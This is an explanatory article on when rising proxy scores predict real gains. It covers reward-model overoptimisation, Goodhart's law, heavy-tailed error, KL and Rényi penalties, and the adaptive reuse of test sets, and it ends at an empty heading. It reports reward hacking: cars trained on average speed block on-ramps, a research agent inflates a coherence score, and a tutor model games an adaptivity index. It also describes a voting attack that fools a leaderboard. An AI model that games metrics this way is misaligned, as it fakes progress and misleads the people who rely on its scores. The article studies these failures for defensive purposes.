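# When a rising proxy score predicts further gains on the target objective

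## What does it mean for a proxy score to predict further gains?

A proxy score is a measurable stand-in for a target objective, the thing one wants to improve but finds difficult or impossible to measure directly. Schools use exam marks as a stand-in for learning, and developers of AI systems use benchmark results as a stand-in for usefulness. An engineer who compares a thousand versions of a system cannot ask experts to examine each one, but can run an automatic test on all of them, keep the version that scores best, change it, and test again. After many rounds, the score has shaped the system as well as measured it, and it is no longer obvious that raising the score further also improves the target.

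### Policies, reward models and two ways to optimise

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on language models. A policy is the model or rule that produces outputs. For a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible answer $y$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy that optimisation starts from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, which serves as the proxy.

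The simplest way to optimise such a score is best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy itself unchanged. This method is hard to beat. OpenAI found that for WebGPT, its model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites than one.

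Reinforcement learning alters the policy, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets a price on moving away from the reference policy.

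### Measuring how much optimisation has happened

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the usual gauge of how far a policy has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy is the average, over answers drawn from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that keeps only the top 1% of the reference policy's answers, in their original proportions, is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the reference policy.

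For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random draw $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats for $n=2$, 3.62 for $n=100$ and 8.21 for $n=10{,}000$. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, so best-of-n is practical only for modest amounts of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as a distance. For the same three values of $n$, $d$ is 0.44, 1.90 and 2.87.

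Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose the reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1. Drawing more samples can at most make a 1 nearly certain, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit. The formula can be far too high for yes-or-no answers, but it is close to exact for long texts because the $n$ samples rarely include the same text twice.

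KL is also a poor way to compare different methods, though it works well within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

### Three claims that sound alike

When people say a proxy score went up, they can be making three different predictions. The first is that a system with a high score is good now. The second is that if the score rises again, the target will rise with it. The third is that the higher-scoring of two systems will be the better base for later work, which is a prediction about versions that nobody has built yet.

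Each claim needs its own evidence. The level claim requires comparing proxy scores with the target on existing outputs. The next-gain claim requires measuring the target before and after a further step of optimisation. The starting-point claim requires developing both systems further and seeing which ends up ahead. People very often make all three claims with only the first kind of evidence.

An invented example separates level from next gain. Suppose an automatic grader gives one point per hundred words, and careful readers rate the same answers out of ten:

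| Length of answer | Proxy score | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 4 |
| 200 words | 2 | 6 |
| 300 words | 3 | 7 |
| 400 words | 4 | 6 |
| 500 words | 5 | 4 |

The policy currently writes between 100 and 300 words. Over that range the score ranks every pair of answers correctly, and an answer that scores 3 is the best the policy writes. Optimisation then pushes the length to 400 words, the score rises from 3 to 4, and the rating drops from 7 to 6. A score of 4 still indicates a decent answer, better than the 100-word ones, but the rise in score wrongly predicted a higher rating. The example is not entirely artificial, since Gao and colleagues mention policies that produced very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

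Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, produced the same failure in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The target was short total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward (negative commuting time, in thousands) fell from −2.28 under the ordinary driving policy to −57.38. A policy trained directly on the target reached −0.93, so it was possible to improve on ordinary driving.

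*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This definition turns the next-gain claim into a strict guarantee, and the paper shows that almost no proxy meets it. If the guarantee has to cover every possible stochastic policy, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant or, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, in the trivial case where the proxy is the true reward on another scale. Any useful version of the claim therefore has to be local, applying to a particular proxy, starting policy and amount of further optimisation.

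The starting policy also matters because a reward model may rank every pair of answers correctly and yet give nearly the same score to all the answers the current policy is likely to write. The optimiser then has almost no gradient to follow. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to achieve a given gain. The bound scales with the variance of the reward to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes it ten times larger. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve the target more slowly than a much less accurate one, and a reward model that works well for one language model can make training very slow for another.

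### Where the gap comes from

Finite test data is the most ordinary reason for a gap between score and target. A system that succeeds on 70% of tasks overall will routinely score about 4.6 percentage points too high or too low on a test of 100 tasks, so a two-point rise may be due to chance. Picking the top scorer from many candidates also tends to select one whose score was raised by luck.

Optimisation itself can also cause a distribution shift. A reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy, and each optimisation step moves the outputs further from those examples, towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The blocked on-ramps are an example. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary driving contained almost no cases that would have shown average speed to be a bad measure.

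Some proxy scores measure something other than the target from the outset. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that had to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that enlarging the codebook (more and finer clusters) trivially raised the coherence score, but at the deeper levels clusters shrank to single items and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers added a constraint and another metric, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once.

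These sources overlap in practice, since a wrong measure often does no harm until optimisation reaches the region where the error matters. One can roughly tell them apart by what would close the gap. More test cases would help if the cause is noise, and fresh judgements of the new outputs would help if it is a shift. Neither will help if the judgements themselves miss what one cares about. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

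### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. Neither wording gives a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The basketball examples below come from *New paper* (2018), a short summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published alongside the taxonomy.

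In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise, and the winner is worse than its score suggests. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. Some of this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the **extremal** variant, very high scores occur in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the correlation. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Gao and colleagues think this variant is the main reason that, past a certain point in their experiments, the target falls while the proxy keeps rising.

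The failure is **causal** when someone raises the score in a way that bypasses the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' marks, which raises the marks without the students learning anything.

In the **adversarial** case, another party with its own aims learns which proxy is in use and adapts to it, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

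Regressional error is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly, but data from within the observed range offer little warning that the score's relationship to the target will break outside it.

### What "the same distribution" rules out

The favourable case for a proxy is in-distribution feedback, where the scored cases come from the same distribution as those used to evaluate the target. Suppose the target is the average success rate over a population of tasks, and the proxy score is the success rate on a fresh random sample of those tasks, judged in the same way. The expected score then equals the target for any policy, even one that optimisation has changed greatly. The observed score differs from the target only because of sampling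 noise, which becomes a bigger problem when the engineer reuses the same sample to choose the next candidate.

A learned reward model can be tested on the same prompts used in policy training but on different answers. Razin and colleagues point out that reward model benchmarks usually measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly, on a fixed collection of prompts and answers. During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. If these prompts and answers differ much from those in the benchmark, the accuracy figure may be misleading.

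Laidlaw and colleagues put a number on how far a correlation observed under the starting policy can carry. If proxy and target have correlation $r$ there, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in target}}{\sigma_{\text{target}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the starting policy and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved, with a heavier penalty than KL on behaviour that used to be rare. Take $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. With $\chi^2=1$ the target must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2=4$ the bound is −0.25, and the same gain in the proxy is compatible with a loss. The correlation has not changed between the two cases, only the distance.

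Matching the cases does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built an index of how well an AI tutor adapts its teaching to a learner, and fine-tuned a model to raise it. On the 30 weakest cases, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know what had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The index scores each teaching decision separately and averages the scores, so the highest-scoring plan repeats one choice through all five activities, and the model learned to do that. It also did this on 200 unseen learners from the same design, where the index rose from 0.30 before fine-tuning to 0.42.

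The study is weaker evidence of lost validity than its headline numbers make it seem. The educators' ratings were already unrelated to the index before fine-tuning, when nearly all of them were 4 or 5, so nobody had shown that the level claim held. The fine-tuned model's explanations had also become generic, which may account for part of the drop. It is clear enough, though, that a test on unseen learners of the same kind would have shown an improvement.

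## If the score is only noisy, does selecting harder on it still help?

The most favourable assumption about an imperfect proxy is that its error is independent of the target. Let $V$ be a candidate's value on the target objective, $X$ the error, and $U = V + X$ the proxy score, where a candidate can be an answer, a trained model or a design. Optimisation means keeping the candidates with high $U$. How their average $V$ changes as selection gets stricter depends on how often very large errors occur.

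### Normal error

Suppose $V$ and $X$ both follow normal distributions with mean zero. For any constant $k$, the covariance of $V - kU$ with $U$ is $\mathrm{Var}(V) - k(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$. Choose $k$ to make this zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $V - kU$ then averages zero whatever the value of $U$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u.$$

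Best-of-n chooses by $U$ alone, so the expected gain in the target is the gain in the proxy times this same fraction. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half:

| Candidates | Average proxy score of the winner | Average target value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.68 to the expected target, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. Returns diminish, but a larger $n$ never lowers the expected target. On average, half of the winner's score is luck, but the winner still has the highest expected target of any candidate. Ranking 100 candidates on the target itself would yield 2.51, so the noisy proxy achieves 71% of the possible gain.

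The formula also helps to decide between testing more versions and testing each version on more tasks. Suppose 100 versions of a system have true success rates that vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each version is tested on a fresh set of 100 tasks, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The fraction is $4/(4+21) = 0.16$, so the top scorer will beat the average by about 12.5 points, of which 2 are real. Testing 1,000 versions this way would raise the real gain to 2.6 points. Using the same number of test runs to give 100 versions 1,000 tasks each would raise it to 4.1 points.

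### A falling correlation can be harmless

When the target and the noise have equal variances, an extra point of proxy score predicts an extra half point of target at every score level. This holds even among the top 1% of candidates by proxy score, where the correlation between proxy and target is only about 0.30, compared with 0.71 over all candidates.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Within the top 1%, proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 1.41 overall. The part of the target that the proxy cannot predict has a standard deviation of 0.71 at every score, so it accounts for most of the target's variation within this group. A better check is to compare the mean target as selection tightens. It rises from 1.24 in the top 10% to 1.88 in the top 1%.

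This matters for reading the theoretical literature, because some of it defines failure by correlation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between score and target among the top scorers goes to zero, and strong when it turns negative. The paper proves that normal error produces the weak kind, with the correlation falling very slowly, but in its plot of that case the expected target rises throughout. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later gave this combination a separate name, "benign".

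### Heavy-tailed error

Normally distributed errors become rare extremely fast as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, that is, if $e^{tx}P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $t>0$. Financial returns are a familiar example.

A proxy score of 8 can come from different combinations of quality $V$ and error $X$. If both are standard normal, an even split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times more likely than 0 quality and 8 error, so candidates with a high score nearly always have a good deal of real quality. If both densities instead fall off as $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, the lopsided split is about three times more likely than the even one. Very high scores then tend to come from one extreme component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

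Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how far this goes. Their theorem assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, and the target's tail must be lighter by a clear margin: for some $p>1$,

$$\frac{t^p\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)} \to 0.$$

Under these conditions $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ tends to $\mathbb{E}[V]$ as the threshold $t$ rises, so extreme selection yields candidates that are no better on average than a random draw. "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this complete loss of the gains, not to a fall below the starting average, which is impossible in the limit under these assumptions.

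They also proved a converse. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, meaning $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)\to 0$, and the target has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected target grows without bound as selection gets harder. Normal and bounded errors both meet the tail condition.

A small example shows the whole curve. Let the target be uniform between 0 and 1. Let the error be at least 0.1, and let it exceed any larger $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.96, which most people would consider high. For a threshold $m$ of 1.1 or more, a candidate with target value $v$ passes with probability $(0.1/(m-v))^3$. Integrating over $v$ gives a mean target of $m/(2m-1)$ among the candidates that pass. Lower thresholds need a slightly longer integral.

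| Lowest proxy score kept | Share of candidates kept | Mean target |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | all | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Keeping one candidate in 560 gives the same average quality as keeping half of them. To pass a threshold of 10, a perfect candidate needs an error of at least 9 and a worthless one needs an error of at least 10. The first is only 1.37 times as likely as the second, so passing the threshold is almost no evidence of quality.

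Exponential error lies on the border between the two regimes, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that it produces a plateau. With the same uniform target and an exponential error of mean 0.1, raising the threshold further once it is above 1 cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of survivors stays the same and their mean target stays at 0.90. When target and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the target does, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets harder.

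El-Mhamdi and Hoang also looked at log-normal error with a bounded target. In their numerical results, the target rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the target's mean must eventually fall back to 0.5, because log-normal error meets the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

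They draw a rule of thumb from their power-law case: with correlation $\rho$, selection should be no stricter than the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of candidates. This limit is the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99 and the top 30% for the table's 0.96, although the actual peak there is at the top 8%. With normal error, there is no peak. A correlation measured over all candidates therefore isn't enough to determine where to stop.

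### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

RLHF uses a KL penalty in the hope that the reward model's errors stay small near the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty offers no guarantee if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches that score within that budget.

The construction leaves nearly all answers alone and raises the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

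Suppose that scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and that the policy changes a fraction $c/t$ of its answers, with $c=10$. When $t=1{,}000$, it changes 1% of its answers, which raises its average proxy score by about 15 points at a divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. When $t$ is one million, it changes one answer in 100,000 and gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. But Kwa and colleagues proved that the average of a light-tailed target must return to its value under the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero.

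These results don't assume independence, but they show only that such policies exist, not that training will find one. The paper speculates that in ordinary penalised training the score and the divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for real gains. It treats training that holds KL at a fixed value as a greater concern, because the easiest way to raise an already large score may then be to make rare errors more extreme while reducing ordinary quality.

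One positive result is that, when the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded target, the expected target under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight $\lambda$ on divergence falls towards zero. This seems to require tails lighter than exponential, although the stated definition of "light" includes exponential tails. For example, with a standard normal target and exponential error with mean 1, the average proxy score goes to infinity as $\lambda$ falls to 1, while the average target rises only to 1. For smaller $\lambda$, no optimal policy exists.

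One remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right],\qquad \alpha>1,$$

which charges far more for answers whose probability has multiplied many times over. At $\alpha=2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, with the same $\chi^2$ as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. In the example above, the move that KL priced at 0.15 and then 0.0003 nats costs 11.5 and then 18.4 nats under $D_2$, so the more extreme version is now the dearer one.

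Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget caps the proxy score whenever the score's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$. For best-of-n, they showed that the score grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, which multiplies the bound by 1.4 for a normal tail ($\theta=2$) and by 4 for $\theta=0.5$. Both results limit how far the proxy can inflate, but neither guarantees any improvement in the target.

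### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more sensible stand-in for a reference policy. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail decays. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

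Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Keeping only the top-scoring answer in about 630,000 would move the policy the same distance from Llama.

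This is decent evidence that the scores are light-tailed in two models, but it doesn't establish that the errors are. Heavy tails in the target and the error could cancel when the two are added, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them, for example by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the resulting outputs rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. In a further experiment, they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses directly, and a heavier upper tail appeared without any such transformation. So a reward model with light-tailed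 scores on ordinary text may still have a heavier tail on the outputs of a policy trained to score highly.

Raising scores to a power keeps their order, so best-of-n would still pick the same answers. The tail of the score distribution matters to an algorithm that averages scores, while the results of one that only ranks them depend on the actual quality of the answers at each rank.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails for 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy. But their scores lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many answers score close to the maximum. This is compatible with what Kwa and colleagues found.

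### When the error depends on where the search goes

The results that guarantee unlimited gains all require independence, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate it. The traffic simulation with the blocked on-ramps violated it too. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on how to model Goodhart's law, suggests a general reason, using the example of a nail factory judged on the number of nails it makes. While the factory is badly run, many changes improve both number and quality. Once those changes have been made, the factory can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker, and the gap between score and value starts to grow with the score.

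Size alone does not make an error harmful. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks all outputs correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour particular outputs, and these need no heavy tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible answers:

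| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under these probabilities, the proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.88. The average quality of a single draw is 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, mostly by replacing B with A. But C becomes more likely to appear as the number of samples grows, and it is selected whenever it appears. The average falls to 0.73 at best-of-20, below that of a single draw, and to 0.47 at best-of-100.

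*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from the distributions studied so far that whether further optimisation helps depends mainly on the relative thickness of the tails. Three answers with scores between 0.48 and 0.64 have no tails to compare, so that conclusion can't carry over to dependent errors.

Independence is also hard to replace with a weaker condition. Kwa and colleagues considered a proxy whose error averages zero at every value of the target. Suppose the target value $V$ is standard normal, and the proxy has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for candidates with $V$ between −1 and 1 but scores all others perfectly. If every score had that noise, the regression formula would give a slope of 0.2, and harder selection would always raise the expected target value. With perfect scoring outside the middle range, the gain is capped, because a score of 10 is far more likely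 to come from a mediocre candidate with a five-sigma error than from a candidate whose true value is 10. The paper gives the limiting target value as 0, but it is 1, because the mediocre candidates nearest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Making the proxy more accurate for the best candidates therefore reduces the gain from hard selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi examined what happens if target and error are jointly normal with covariance $c$. The slope becomes

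$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c}.$$

They assume that the target varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when the target has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is $c=-1.5$. But the slope is the same at every score, so selecting on such a proxy would lower the expected target from the first step, and a simple check at the start would detect this. For the target to rise and then fall, it must depend on the score in a way that a joint normal distribution can't express.

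The outcome is worse when the error both depends on the target and has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a heavier tail where the target is worse. Selecting harder on the proxy then drives the expected target to minus infinity, and checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem. In a related example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, poor candidates get the largest errors and the target falls to its minimum of zero.

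Kwa and colleagues think dependence is also the most likely reason the gold rewards measured by Gao and colleagues fell, since light-tailed independent error should not have caused the fall. Answers with a large error may have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues allow for other explanations, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones.

Labelled outcomes are the most direct way to find out. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares the rank of the proxy score with true quality inside a fixed pool of candidates. This method needs labels, unlike methods based on the scores' tails, but it can catch an answer like C, whose score looks ordinary.

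The independence assumption is most plausible for the sampling noise of a fresh test. Whether the sampled tasks are easy has almost nothing to do with how good a version is, and a success rate can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. The calculation with 100 versions and 100 tasks is therefore reliable, as long as the tasks used to score each version weren't also used to produce it.

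## How often can the same test data be reused before its score misleads?

The calculation with 100 versions and 100 tasks assumed a fresh set of tasks for every version. Engineers usually have one test set and reuse it after each change. Even if its $n$ cases come from the same distribution as the evaluation of the target, reuse can make the score misleading. How misleading depends on whether earlier scores influence which candidates are chosen later. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis.

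### A list fixed in advance

A test set can serve a very long list of candidates if nobody changes the list after seeing a score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one candidate's score misses its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ candidates, the chance of at least one such miss is at most $k$ times that. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

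$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta = 5\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the size of the test set in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate, 2.3 for 1,000 candidates and 3.0 for a million. The margin is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand adds less than one point in these examples.

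### How a vote can fool the test

The guarantee no longer holds once a candidate may depend on earlier scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that the worst-case error is then of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ scored candidates and $n$ test examples. With $n=10{,}000$ and $k=1{,}000$ this is 0.32, so the worst-case error is on the order of 30 percentage points, compared with 2 under the guarantee.

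A majority vote can produce an error about this large. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that does this in 2015. If a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips, no system can truly do better than 50%. The attacker submits 1,000 rules that answer at random, and their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The attacker then keeps each rule that scored above 50% and reverses each rule that scored below, which leaves 1,000 rules that beat chance on this test by an average of 0.4 points. The final system answers each question by a majority vote among these rules.

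On any one question, the small advantages of the $k$ rules add up in proportion to $k$, while the random disagreement among them grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. The vote scores about 60% on the test, but it would score 50% on new questions because the rules match the answers to these 10,000 cases only by chance. With $n$ test cases, the gain over 50% is roughly $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$, and the factor of $\frac{1}{\pi}$ reduces the 30 points from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to 10. Giving more weight to rules that scored further from 50% raises the gain to 12 points. With 10,000 submissions, even the unweighted vote reaches 79% on the test.

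The attacker adapted only once, at the very end. The earlier guarantee doesn't cover the vote because it wasn't on the list of 1,000 rules. A list containing the vote for every possible pattern of keeping and reversing would cover it, but that list has $2^{1000}$ entries. With $2^{1000}$ in place of $k$, the formula above gives a margin of 19 points.

The same counting works for any developer who sees exact scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that each score on $n$ cases can take $n+1$ values. A developer who responds to each value in a fixed way could therefore have reached any of up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ candidates by round $k$. The logarithm of that number is about $k\log n$, which leads to an error of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$. The error depends on how many candidates the developer might have reached, and revealing less about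 the scores reduces that number.

### The Ladder

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard's organiser publishes a new score only if the submission beats the best published score by some margin $\eta$.

A published score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ at most $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard's full history can therefore be recorded by listing only the rounds in which the score changed and the new values to the nearest $\eta$. There are about $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ possible histories, and the logarithm of that number is about $\frac{1}{\eta}\log(k/\eta)$ instead of $k \log n$. A smaller $\eta$ allows more histories, which increases the error from reusing the test data, while a larger $\eta$ increases the error from rounding the score. Balancing the two gives an error of about $((\log k)/n)^{1/3}$, or 9 points in the running example, ignoring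 constants. This is larger than the error for a fixed list but far smaller than $\sqrt{k/n}$, and it hardly grows with further submissions.

The voting attack reveals almost nothing on such a leaderboard. Even if any improvement counted as a record, 1,000 random rules would set only about seven, so the attacker would see about seven scores instead of 1,000. The tradeoff is that the Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

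### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect the test data with noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and a holdout set (the test data). The developer has full access to a separate training set and can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

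1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, for example 0.01, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the developer has overfitted to the training data. Thresholdout returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, takes one unit from a budget $B$ and draws new noise for the threshold.
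5. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single holdout case would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers, so a developer who works from those answers can't fit the individual cases. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with $n$, as long as the number that use up budget grows more slowly than $n^2$.

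The researchers tested Thresholdout on pure noise. Each of 20,000 data points had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, and the researchers split the points evenly between a training set and a holdout set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by vote. This is a normal way to select variables. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the tolerance of the true value. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

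Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs far more data than that experiment used. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of 10, their theorem requires about 69 million holdout cases.

### What fresh test sets cost

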